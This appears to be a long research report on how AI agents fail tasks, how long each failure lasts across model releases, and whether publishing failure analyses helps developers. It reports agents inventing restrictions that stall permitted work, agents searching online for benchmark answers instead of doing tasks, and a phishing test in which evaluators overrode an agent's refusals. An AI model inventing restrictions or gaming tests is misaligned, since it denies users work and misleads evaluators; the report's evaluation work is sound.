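|---|---|---|
| Repeated a failed action | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoned the task prematurely | 8 | 16 |
| Reasoned or calculated wrongly | 6 | 7 |
| Planned badly or chose the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Repeated actions fell from 39% of failures with GPT-4 to 6% with o1. The samples are small, so the true share could be from 24% to 56% for GPT-4 and from 2% to 20% for o1. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Because o1 also failed less often overall, failures from repeated actions must have fallen proportionally even more when measured against all attempts.

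The rise in premature abandonment, from 26% to 50%, is much less certain. The ranges, 14% to 43% and 34% to 66%, overlap, so the rate may not have risen at all. If o1 failed only about half as many tasks as GPT-4, the two agents would have abandoned about the same number. Kwa and colleagues warn that o1's failures came from harder tasks, since it had passed the easier ones, and that the result may reflect a quirk of o1.

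The warning matters for the row on wrong reasoning, which accounts for about a fifth of the failures of both GPT-4 and o1. Yet the researchers concluded from reading the transcripts that newer models reasoned much better. For example, when asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o looked for the tallest building completed that year, whereas o1-preview correctly included older buildings. Agents that reason better get further, and then make reasoning mistakes on harder problems.

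The two agents also used different scaffolds, which might explain part of the fall in repeated actions. GPT-4 wrote one command at a time, which its scaffold ran. The team gave o1 a different scaffold because the model seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. At each step, o1 wrote a plan, three commands based on the plan and three independent of it. It then scored all six twice, and the scaffold ran the command with the best average. An agent that must propose six commands is less likely to repeat one that has just failed.

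But the scaffold can't be the whole explanation, because Kwa and colleagues saw the same improvement in models that shared GPT-4's scaffold. GPT-4 Turbo put a stray backslash in a Python file, tried many times to fix the error and gave up. A later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made a mess of a file over several attempts, but then rewrote it from scratch. The researchers say recovery improved starting with GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

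General progress in training is the most likely cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers had begun training models on long sequences of actions and rewarding success at the end, which would discourage useless repetition even if no one targeted it specifically. They add that this may have been a one-time gain. Their counts can't have prompted the change, since they published them in March 2025, after o1 came out.

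### "Context anxiety"

A more recent failure appeared and disappeared within eight weeks. On 29 September 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*. It reported that the model took shortcuts or left work unfinished when it estimated that it was about to run out of context window, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how much room it had, giving figures that were very precise but wrong.

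Cognition had not noticed this in earlier models. A new model can therefore introduce failures as well as remove them, and an old taxonomy won't have categories for the new ones.

Instructions at the start of a session weren't enough to stop the habit, so Cognition repeated them at the end of the prompt. It also switched on a version of the model with a million-token window but let the agent use only 200,000 tokens. This worked well, and the model behaved as if it had plenty of room.

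Anthropic ran into the same problem with its own scaffold for long software projects. Scaffolds usually handle a full context window by compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary so the same agent can continue. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 still wrapped up too early after compaction, so the company used context resets, which clear the window and start a fresh agent with a written handover. Resets made the scaffold slower, more complicated and more expensive to run.

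Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 56 days after Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's engineer took the resets out, reporting that the new model "largely removed that behavior". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, reporting that on the same scaffold the behaviour "was gone" and the resets had become "dead weight". Anthropic published its guide to the scaffold also in November, so a developer who copied the resets for use with Opus 4.5 may not have needed them.

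Neither Anthropic nor Cognition gives a rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the failure is gone or only "largely removed". Opus is also Anthropic's larger and more expensive line of models, and customers who stayed with Sonnet 4.5 still had the problem. Anthropic does not say whether it trained Opus 4.5 to stop doing this or whether the behavior went away by itself. The record does show two successive repairs: scaffold changes that worked around the failure in Sonnet 4.5, then a new model that made those changes unnecessary.

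### The end of the sprints

Anthropic's scaffolds also used to break a project into small pieces. In the three-agent version these pieces were "sprints", and the plan for the retro game program had ten of them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. The company's engineer then removed the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without them. The evaluator, which had graded every sprint, now ran only after the generator had finished a full version. On tasks the new model could do reliably alone, the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense.

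This is weaker evidence of a disappearance than the case of the resets. The engineer tried the old scaffold on a game program and the new one on a music program, so both the model and the task changed. The new scaffold also kept the evaluator, which may have caught mistakes that the sprints used to prevent. In its second round of feedback on the music program, the evaluator still found missing features, such as splitting a clip or resizing it by dragging its edge. Opus 4.6 could work coherently on a long project, but without the evaluator it still skipped details and left some features half built.

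### What persisted into mid-2026

Despite these improvements, agents still fail to complete most of the longer tasks in tests of computer use. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June, has 108 office and professional tasks on a simulated desktop. The typical task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning 54.8% of the available partial credit. The same model scores 83.5% on the older version of the benchmark, whose tasks take a person about two minutes.

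The agents could usually click the right buttons and write working code, but they failed because they lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check the result. In one task, the agent had to fill in a purchase-order workbook while colleagues sent messages that changed the rules, the budget and the choice of vendor. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in order but missed one approval. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row.

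Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

*OSWORLD 2.0* also classifies what agents were doing throughout each run. Repetition almost never took up more than 2% of any model's activity, which fits the decline that METR saw in o1. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them took up less than 7%. Because these agents failed most of their tasks, they probably spent so little time on repairs because they missed many of their mistakes or left them alone, not because they made few.

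The evidence on some of these weaknesses is thin. Only 10 of the 108 tasks change while the agent is working. The benchmark's account of how agents fail consists mainly of examples, so it gives no baseline for measuring a decline. But the group released the tasks and the agents' runs, so somebody could count the failures and repeat the count with a newer model.

Some of these weaknesses are at least as old as METR's first comparison. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents assumed they knew how to do a task and looked for information only after failing. For example, agents with a manual for a programming interface usually guessed the commands first and opened the manual after an error. The desktop agents of 2026 similarly guessed instead of asking the user. Anthropic's September 2026 system card still lists stating guesses as facts among the weaknesses of Anthropic's best model.

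### Failing the same target three times

A failure might persist in a benchmark because agents are unreliable, passing a task one day and failing it the next. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by running every system three times. The benchmark simulates 60 days in the life of a user with unresolved problems, such as an insurer's claim that a premium is unpaid when the bank has a receipt. The agent has to discover 24 such problems in each of eight simulated lives and deal with them before their deadlines.

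GPT-6 Astra resolved 61.6% of the problems, Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 36.1%, and the other four systems resolved between 23.6% and 48.3%. Astra ran on its own scaffold, which may account for part of its lead. Chance explains only some of the failures. Of all failures, 64.8% were on problems that the same system failed in all three runs, compared with about 41% expected if each system had failed at random at its own average rate.

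A problem that one system always fails may still be solvable by another current system. The five systems that shared a scaffold produced 425 cases in which one of them failed a problem on all three attempts. In 305 of these, another of the five solved the problem at least once. All five failed every attempt on only 24 of the 192 problems. A regulator who read about one model's failures would therefore get a poor idea of what a rival's model could do at the same time.

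The systems also failed for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,936 failures and had people check every label:

| Main problem | All systems | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Grok 4.6 | Qwen 3.8 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't find, combine or retain information | 30.2% | 46.9% | 46.3% | 13.7% | 24.9% |
| Didn't take or adjust an available action | 21.3% | 10.4% | 10.1% | 47.7% | 12.9% |
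| Invented a restriction | 18.9% | 2.4% | 23.4% | 22.3% | 29.8% |
| Lost track of what had changed | 6.4% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Carried out an action wrongly | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Unclear from the record | 21.3% | 38.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% | 18.8% |

The invented restrictions show how a mistake can last for days. On day 19 of one run, Qwen asked for a rent review, and the office rejected it because the evidence didn't match the procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing, although nobody had asked for one, and made a note to try again once it arrived. It was still waiting on day 24.

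The same systems were good at repairs when somebody told them what to fix. In 225 cases, an office sent a request back for correction or resolved only part of it, and left enough time to respond. The agents sent an acceptable follow-up in all of these cases and solved the problem in 200. GPT-4 in 2023 often couldn't use a plain error message, so this looks like a real improvement. However, the newer agents often failed to return to a stalled job without such a prompt.

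Small experiments suggest that targeted repairs would also fix some of the remaining failures. Zhang and colleagues gave an older Qwen model a false note that banned contact with someone it was allowed to contact. The model made the permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 attempts with the false note and in all 60 after they corrected it. In another experiment, they resumed failed Gemini runs from three saved points and supplied the missing facts. At two of the points, successes rose from none of three attempts to all three. The third produced no clear successes, and most of its outcomes were too ambiguous to score. A reminder to review possible next steps helped much less, with one success in six attempts. In each case the researchers already knew what was wrong, whereas a scaffold in ordinary use would have to identify the problem first.

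### Early stopping on a phone

Early stopping has outlived context anxiety. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, tested agents on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps belonging to one fictional user. Five models from leading companies failed 422 of 665 runs in the version where they could read a text description of the screen as well as a picture of it. The researchers sorted the failures by when the agent stopped and how much it had done:

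- **Ran out of steps (51%).** The agent used all 50 steps it was allowed.
- **Gave up (26%).** It stopped early, having met less than 67% of the criteria.
- **Stopped prematurely (23%).** It stopped early with at least 67% of the criteria met. In one such run, GPT-5.4 found the fare and arrival time for a taxi but never pressed the button to request it.

The agents therefore stopped before the limit in 49% of failures, almost the same share as METR found for o1. The match is partly a coincidence because the tasks and definitions differ. METR counted only early stops that came with a nonsensical or unchecked answer. With a lower step limit, some of the runs that stopped early would have fallen into the largest category, runs that reached the limit.

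That largest category is poor evidence of what the models can't do. On tasks that depended on the user's personal history, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed 17% by step 30 and 54% by step 50, so a higher step limit might have turned more failures into successes. The interface also affected the results. The same model passed 26% of all tasks with screenshots alone, and 52% when it had the text description and a command for opening apps.

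Looping has also lasted longer in small models than in the leading ones. Jang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a small open model, got stuck repeating one action in 60 of its 119 failures. When a user asked for an alarm at 6:45, it made the same swipe 38 times. They couldn't produce a reliable count for the leading models, because their automatic test also flagged harmless scrolling. Repetition hasn't vanished from the leading models, though, since Anthropic's September card lists repeating actions that aren't working. Zhang and colleagues found that models, mostly Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept trying to carry out steps they had already completed. More than half of the affected problems still counted as solved, so the success rate hid the repetition.

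### How long each failure lasted

An interval in the table is blank where nobody has compared an earlier and a later model on the same measure. Each interval runs from the earlier model's release to the later one's, so it shows only that the failure had gone by the later release, and developers may have fixed it earlier.

| Failure | Documented by | Last strong report | Present state | Interval |
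|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a failed action | March 2025, in GPT-4 from November 2023 | June 2026, in a small open model | Rare in leading models, not gone | 13 months, as a share of failures and on different scaffolds |
| Wrapping up near the context limit | September 2025, in Sonnet 4.5 | The same model | Gone or nearly gone from Opus 4.5 on, by Anthropic's account | 56 days |
| Needing sprints to build a large program | March 2026, in Opus 4.5 | The same model | Opus 4.6 managed without them | 73 days, on different tasks |
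| Stopping before the job is done | March 2025, in o1 | June 2026, on phone tasks | Persists | |
| Guessing instead of looking or asking | March 2025 | September 2026, in Anthropic's card | Persists | |
| Not checking the result | March 2025 | September 2026, in Anthropic's card | Persists | |
| Missing a change to the task | June 2026, on desktop tasks | The same test | Persists | |
| Inventing a restriction | October 2026 | The same test | From 2% of Astra's failures to 30% of Qwen's | |

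The failures that disappeared quickly were narrow, each tied to a particular trigger or scaffold component, while those that persist have broad names. The difference is partly due to labelling, because "stopping before the job is done" covers many causes, and the category remains when one of them, such as context anxiety, goes away.

General progress in the models probably explains most of the lasting improvement in this table. Targeted repairs came sooner, sometimes on the day the model came out, but they mostly helped people who used a particular scaffold. Their effects are hard to separate completely, because companies don't publish what they trained a model to stop doing.

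### How long a claim of inability stays valid

A claim about one model on one scaffold can stop being true as soon as somebody changes the scaffold. If a company had argued in September 2025 that Sonnet 4.5 couldn't finish a dangerous task because it always wrapped up too soon, Cognition's larger-window workaround might have made that argument wrong on the day of release. A claim about a company's models in general lasts at most until a new model lacks the weakness, which took 56 days in this case. METR's six-month projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered more than three times as long, but it relied on a trend and a margin of safety rather than a named failure.

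An argument that an agent can't do a dangerous task lasts longer if several separate weaknesses each block the task. Suppose each new model has a 25% chance of removing each weakness. After four new models, a single weakness has a 32% chance of remaining (0.75⁴). With three weaknesses, the chance that at least one remains is 68%. This assumes that the weaknesses disappear independently. General progress may remove several at once, so the true figure is probably lower.

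An evaluator shouldn't take comfort from a weakness that persists, either. Early stops made up half of o1's failures, when Kwa and colleagues put its time horizon at about 39 minutes. They also made up about half of the failures on phone tasks in a group of agents that included Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR later put at 12 hours. METR had enlarged its set of tasks between the two estimates, but agents had plainly become able to do far longer tasks while the failure kept the same label. A safety case has to show where in a dangerous task the agent would stop, which can't be determined from the label.

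The intervals also don't transfer well from one kind of work to another. METR's trend comes from software tasks, where the time a person needs is a good guide to how hard a task is for an agent. On the desktop tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, only 11% of the tasks that are easy for people were also easy for agents, and 44% were hard for them. An agent can overcome a weakness in programming but still show it when it has to watch a moving window or edit a video.

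An evaluator can check whether a claim still holds by rerunning the old tasks on every new model and scaffold. One pass through the 108 desktop tasks with Opus 4.8 cost about $7,800 at the reported average of $72 a task, which is little for a company that releases a model every few months. Having people read and label the failures would take longer, but without that step the evaluator would learn only that the score had risen, not whether the weakness in the safety case was gone.

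## Whether developers learn anything from published analyses

When a failure disappears after an analysis of it is published, the developer may have learned about it from the analysis, or may have already known about it and fixed it anyway. Only the first case counts as counterfactual uplift, which Christiano expects to be small but nobody has measured.

### Half an hour or a day and a half

For one published failure and one developer, the uplift is roughly

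uplift = c × t × s

Here c is the chance that the developer didn't already know about the failure, t is the time that reading about it saves, and s is the share of the developer's progress that depended on repairing it. The formula includes s because an early repair speeds up only the progress that depends on it. If a developer gets a repair a month early and a tenth of its progress depended on that repair, it gains about three days.

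Every input in this table is an assumption, made up for illustration, with a plausible range in brackets.

| | Leading laboratory | Small open-source team |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it didn't know (c) | 5% (1% to 50%) | 50% (20% to 90%) |
| Time saved (t) | 20 days (5 to 40) | 30 days (1 to 90) |
| Share of progress (s) | 2% (1% to 5%) | 10% (5% to 20%) |
| **Uplift** | **29 minutes** | **1.5 days** |
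| Uplift if only c varies | 6 minutes to 4.8 hours | 0.6 to 2.7 days |
| Uplift if only t varies | 7 to 58 minutes | 1.2 hours to 4.5 days |
| Uplift if only s varies | 14 minutes to 1.2 hours | 0.75 to 3 days |

Doubling any input doubles the result, so the input that varies most matters most. For the laboratory, that is c, what it already knew. For the small team, it is t, the time it would have needed to find the cause. A team that would have needed three months gains 90 times as much as one that would have needed a day.

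Half an hour from one report is negligible, but a laboratory can read many reports. At the central figures, a hundred a year would gain it two days, or 20 days if it hadn't known about half of the failures. One evaluator's decision to publish may therefore matter very little, even if routine publishing across the field matters somewhat.

The formula counts a failure as either known or unknown to the developer. But a laboratory may have logged a failure and left it fortieth on its list of things to fix until an outside report traced half of all failed runs to it. This is Bostrom's attention hazard. To include it, c has to be the chance that the developer didn't know about the failure or hadn't acted on it.

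### What a laboratory has in its own logs

A leading developer can study far more failed runs than the outsiders who write about its agents. It has its staff's sessions and, as far as its privacy terms allow, its customers'. Outsiders have mostly studied benchmark runs, according to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which instead examines 20,574 real sessions.

With so many runs, the logs will probably contain even an uncommon failure. If a mistake occurs in 2% of runs, the chance that 200 runs include at least one example is 98% (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) reports that failures within one fixed system tend to fall into a limited number of kinds and to recur. But it also describes failure records with labelled root causes as extremely scarce. A developer may therefore have many examples of a failure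 without knowing what causes it.

The most direct evidence about any one laboratory comes from Anthropic, which said its employees had already spent months on the kinds of failure it published in its April 2026 card. Anthropic probably learned little from its outside partner's findings, which largely matched those of its own staff.

Different groups also keep describing the same failures. Anthropic's November 2025 post on scaffolds described agents that "declare the job done" too early. On 17 February 2026, *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) described the most common failure at LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents. The agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided that it looked fine and stopped. A day later, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents "declare victory"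 without checking. Neither February post is likely to have prompted the other, because they appeared only a day apart, though both teams could have read Anthropic's. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* lists further catalogues from companies that run agents, including Latitude's, which has six failure types, among them partial completion, imagined completion and infinite loops.

Developers have also arrived at similar repairs independently. Anthropic wrote that the developer community had "converged on similar insights" to its own about scaffolds. One example is the "Ralph Wiggum" method, a script that sends an agent back to work whenever it tries to stop. Osmani also thinks Anthropic arrived independently at its design with a separate evaluator.

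These failures are all hard to miss. Anyone who runs an agent for a week will see it stop early, so agreement about early stopping is weak evidence about subtler problems. "Context anxiety" was subtler, and Cognition, an outsider, described it months before Anthropic did. Cognition may not have noticed it first, though, because a company can know about a failure for months before it writes a blog post.

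### What laboratories may have missed

Outsiders can build a better scaffold around a laboratory's model than the laboratory did, which suggests that laboratories have not dealt with everything that holds their agents back. In METR's rough comparison in 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a much longer time horizon on METR's scaffold than on OpenAI's. But in *Evaluating Deep Agents CLI on Terminal Bench 2.0* (Trivedy and Yurtsev, 2025), LangChain's scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 42.5% of 89 command-line tasks, level with Anthropic's own Claude Code.

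*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap on the same tasks. In its recorded runs, an outside scaffold called ForgeCode succeeded on the first attempt 81.8% of the time, and Claude Code 57.5%. The two sets of runs may have used different models, which would account for some of the gap. A scaffold tuned for a leaderboard also doesn't have to be cheap, fast and safe for millions of customers, so Anthropic may have known about some of these improvements and not wanted them.

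Researchers at AI labs use outside work. Rahman and colleagues, some of whom work at Google Research and Google DeepMind, drafted their 88 failure categories partly from the published literature on agent errors and took most of their runs from datasets that other groups released. Google has plenty of failed runs of its own, but researchers who plan to publish may choose public data because they can share it.

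### Following one taxonomy

The taxonomy whose influence is easiest to trace is MAST, the list of 14 failure types from the 2025 paper *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. It was soon built into working software. Potato's *Agent Failure-Mode Taxonomy (MAST)* describes a labelling program that loads all 14 types with a one-line setting, so users don't have to write their own codebook. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites MAST and a second failure study as the reasons for its design, which relies on redundancy and consensus instead of trying to improve each agent. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) condenses MAST into four categories and pairs each with a signal for repair.

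Sebin and colleagues, who include some of MAST's authors, applied it to 310 runs in which agents diagnosed faults in IT systems. They turned the counts into advice for each model:

| Model | What the labels showed | Recommended repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Averaged 2.6 failure types per failed run; often stopped before checking its diagnosis | Require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before the agent may stop |
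| Kimi K2 | In 92% of failed runs, did something other than what it had reasoned it should do; also stopped too early or looped | Let ordinary software decide when the run ends |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Averaged 5.3 types per failed run; lost track of earlier conversation in 24% of runs | Clean up the working history and catch errors early |

An engineer could start on any of these repairs the same day, but Sebin and colleagues didn't try them on these agents. Their advice is also not entirely consistent. They call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure, then list it among the flaws agents can recover from.

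Citations like these show that people read MAST, but not that it improves their agents. Two experiments come closer to showing an improvement. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that repairs failed runs by going back to an earlier step, trying several ways forward and using a model to judge which looks most promising. The model's instructions include MAST's 14 failure types as a checklist.

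The agents solved 20 of 66 tasks (30.3%) with the checklist and 17 (25.8%) without it. Repeated runs of the full system differed by as much as two tasks, and the version with the checklist also processed about 21% more text. The checklist may have helped, but a difference of three tasks isn't enough to establish that.

Cemri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on MAST, ran the more informative test. Their tool, AdaMAST, builds a failure taxonomy for an agent from its own transcripts, with no human labelling. They compared several kinds of feedback. On two sets of software repair tasks, the agent paused at checkpoints to look for its own mistakes. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, an automated search used the feedback to redesign the system.

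| Feedback | SWE-agent with GPT-5 (50 tasks) | Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 (150 runs) | OlympiadBench (655 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 64.0% | 84.6% |
| Free-text criticism | 60% | not tested | 87.9% |
| MAST, the published list | 68% | 67.3% | 89.5% |
| A taxonomy made from the agent's own runs | 70% | 70.7% | 91.9% |

MAST's value to a developer depends on what they would have done without it. It gains a team eight points on SWE-agent and 1.6 on OlympiadBench over asking the agent for free-text criticism, but nothing over making its own taxonomy, which did at least as well in every comparison. The laboratories have the most transcripts from which to make a taxonomy, so this supports the low value of c in their column.

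The differences are small in absolute terms. The last two rows differ by one task for SWE-agent and by five runs for Claude Code. The models that wrote the new taxonomies may also have been trained on text about MAST, in which case publication contributed to the results in the last row too.

A homemade list does better partly because specific types of failure don't carry over well from one field to another. Cemri and colleagues made taxonomies for six fields and measured the overlap between each pair, dividing the number of types on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.14, which is about the overlap between two lists of 20 types that share five. When they grouped the types into broad families, the overlap rose to 0.50. *AgentRx* also has four failure labels with no counterpart in MAST, including one for requests that no available tool can carry out.

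For the same reason, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that engineers can't tell from a system's design which of the 14 failures it is likely to show. The proportions of failures in broad categories may be more consistent across systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found that 44% of the labels for its own agents fell under system design and 32% under misalignment between agents, compared with 42% and 37% in the original study. But these broad categories are the least useful to an engineer deciding what to change.

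### A description, a test and a pile of transcripts

A failure analysis can help a developer through three separate channels, which people who argue about publication often run together. The sales agent that ignored "0 rows read" shows the difference:

| What the evaluator publishes | In the sales example | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A description | "The agent carries on after a file returns no rows" | Think of a repair, then find a way to check that it works |
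| A test | Fifty folders with mismatched column names, and a program that checks the total | Try many repairs and keep whichever scores best |
| Transcripts | Five hundred runs in which the warning appears, each marked where it went wrong | Train a model to avoid or detect the mistake |

MAST's influence came mainly through the first channel. An evaluator can publish a description without the test, or a test without any transcripts. Evidence that one channel speeds developers up is therefore not a reason to close the others.

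Descriptions and transcripts are less distinct than they appear in the table. In Cemri and colleagues' software study, labelling each run with its failure types cut the relevant material to about an eighteenth of its length, but 89% of the runs still had a unique combination of labels. An evaluator who withholds the transcripts but publishes each run's labels is still releasing a lot of information.

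### Tests as targets

Once a test is public, developers can optimise for it. Trivedy describes how LangChain did this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same 89 command-line tasks. The team kept the model fixed and changed only the scaffold:

1. The agent attempted the tasks, and LangChain's software stored every action.
2. Several agents read the failed runs in parallel, and another combined their findings into suggested changes.
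3. The team made the changes and ran the tasks again. Trivedy calls a person's help in checking the proposals useful but not required.

LangChain's score rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, moving it from just outside the top 30 on the public leaderboard into the top five. The repairs included a checklist that appears when the agent tries to finish and a warning that appears after it has edited one file many times. In some runs, the agent had tried small variations on the same broken approach more than ten times.

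The public test exposed these failures, so LangChain didn't need anyone to report them. Trivedy also says that automating the analysis saved hours. If a small team can diagnose its agent that quickly, t in its column belongs near the bottom of the range, and a published description saves it perhaps a day. Any small company can also pay for this kind of help. LangChain's sales material quotes a customer whose engineers read full conversations with users, and who uses a LangChain product that groups failures and suggests changes to the code.

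Some of the 13.7 points probably come from fitting the scaffold to the test. The team told the agent that automated tests would measure its work and warned it when time was running out, although Trivedy points out that ordinary programming rarely has strict time limits. Choosing the scaffold with the best score can also inflate the result. If every task had an independent 60% chance of success on each run, the best of ten equally good scaffolds would score about 8 points above its true rate on 89 tasks. Real tasks vary less from run to run, so the inflation would be smaller.

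Companies that train models use outside tests too. NVIDIA adapted LangChain's scaffold to its own model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, after the model failed a test of the scaffold's file-reading tool. The model had to report the last line of a long file, but the tool returned only part of the file at a time. The model read only the first part and answered "x" instead of "opal-fox-91". With the test, NVIDIA knew exactly which failure to work on and could check whether it had been fixed.

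The risk that developers will train on a test depends on what it measures. A company has little commercial reason to train on a test of bioweapons knowledge, but a test of AI research measures skills close to what it wants to sell. An evaluator can keep a test of AI research private and still describe how agents fail it.

### Guards on the transcripts

The clearest evidence of reuse is for transcripts. Rahman and colleagues trained their verifier mostly on other groups' runs, and their own release adds 1,423 runs with 44,341 labelled steps. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) recommends using its published transcripts to train small models that locate failures. LangChain has also released transcripts from its Terminal-Bench work.

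Evaluators who want people to read transcripts but not train models on them often put a canary string, which is a long random code, in every file. Developers who cooperate can search their training data for the code and drop any document that contains it. The code also helps to detect developers who don't cooperate. A code with 122 random bits has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so a model that can complete it from the first few characters has almost certainly trained on something that contained it. However, that might have been only a web page discussing the canary. The protection is also lost when somebody copies a transcript without its code.

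The other protection is encryption. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton-led project, shared all 2.5 billion tokens of its agents' logs. It encrypts them so that programs collecting web pages for training data don't pick them up by accident. It also publishes instructions for decrypting them, so any researcher or company that decides to read the logs can do so.

Unlike canary strings, encryption also guards against search-time contamination, because a search engine can't index the contents of an encrypted file. Scale Labs gave this name to its finding that agents with web access sometimes come across a test's questions and answers online during the test and copy them. In the Princeton project's logs, some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts such datasets, instead of doing the task.

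Neither protection stops engineers from learning from a published description. An engineer who has read that agents ignore empty files can use the idea whether or not the page contained a canary string.

### What a measurement would need

The missing evidence is mostly dates: when a developer first logged each published failure internally, when it decided to work on the failure, when its engineers read the outside report, and when the repair went in. Companies keep these records for their own use. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which draws on 22 incident reports that one agent system's operator wrote to a fixed format, argues that such reports should record timing as well as causes.

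An outside assessor could start with one laboratory. It would choose 40 published failures before seeing the laboratory's records, then look up each one in them. If the laboratory had already logged 36 of them, c would be about 10%, with a 95% range from 4% to 23%. With the other two inputs as assumed, a report would be worth between 23 minutes and 2.2 hours to the laboratory. The assessor could publish the count and keep the records confidential.

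The assessor would also have to judge whether the laboratory had understood each failure or only logged it. Checking the dates would be more reliable than asking the company, which has a reason to exaggerate what it learns from outsiders if it wants them to stop publishing, and to understate it if it supports openness.

For small teams, an experiment would work better because it would directly measure the time a failure analysis saves. Researchers could give the analysis to half of a group of teams whose agents share a weakness, and see how much sooner those teams repair it than the other half.

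Without such evidence the estimates stay very wide. If all three inputs vary across their assumed ranges at once, one report saves a leading laboratory between 43 seconds and a day, and a small team between 14 minutes and 16 days.

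## What evaluation reports disclose and what readers can check

Publishing a failure analysis does little harm if developers gain little from it, but it is worth doing only if someone else benefits. The people most likely to benefit are those who want to check a claim that an agent can't do something dangerous. How much they can check depends on what evaluators disclose, which has varied widely since 2023.

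ARC Evals (now METR) first described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in outline, then published a fuller paper, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). METR has since evaluated OpenAI's models under agreements that limit what it can publish. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why the institute reads the transcripts of its own tests.

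| Report | What readers got | What they didn't get | Stated reason | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, first account (2023) | An outline of some of the work | Transcripts, agent details, any long discussion of strengths and weaknesses | Caution, by Christiano's account | Almost nothing |
| ARC Evals, later paper (2023) | Results for 4 agents on 12 tasks, task specifications, one annotated run | The agents' code, a volunteer's identity | None for the code, privacy for the volunteer | Whether the tasks suit the claim, and why one run failed |
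| METR on GPT-5 (2025) | Results and a list of redactions | The redacted material | Confidentiality | Where the gaps are |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | Results, counts of disputed runs, a summary of OpenAI's assurances, two excerpts of the model's reasoning | OpenAI's fuller answers, some of the basis for the projection | OpenAI's confidential technical information | The reasoning from scores to conclusion, but not the assurances |
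| UK AISI's transcript study (2025) | Pass rates, counts of refusals and tool calls, short excerpts | Model names, real tasks, the exact system prompt | The prompt might affect later tests | How refusals distort scores, but not for any named model |

### One annotated run

The 2023 paper tested skills that an AI would need to survive on its own, such as setting up a server. Readers can closely follow one agent's failed attempt to get a consenting student's university login with a phishing email, because the paper describes the attempt and prints the agent's serious errors in italics. The first error was researching a different person with the same name, which happened because the agent had left the student's university out of its instructions to a helper agent. It then wrote the email around the wrong person's interests.

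That much detail lets a reader see that a small change to the scaffold might have prevented the error. But Kinniment and colleagues chose this run to show interesting abilities and limitations, so readers can't tell from it what went wrong in the other 47.

The evaluators also disclosed how often they had stepped in. The agent refused to continue ten times in this run, in about 6% of its actions, and each time a person replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task." If they had let the refusals stand, the run would have measured the model's willingness to do the task instead of its ability.

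Kinniment and colleagues stated that their tests did not establish an upper limit on the risk from a model, a conclusion modest enough for this evidence.

### What OpenAI had to approve

METR listed the redactions in its GPT-5 report and stated that none affected the conclusions. Readers can't confirm this claim from the list, but they can at least see which parts of the argument are incomplete.

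OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would look only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. It warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

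Readers can still check much of it. METR published its results with and without the runs it disputed, so readers can see how much those runs matter. According to its published timetable, METR learned on 12 November that a bug might have affected the model it was testing, collected its main results after that, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th. Readers may reasonably question how thorough the work could be in two days.

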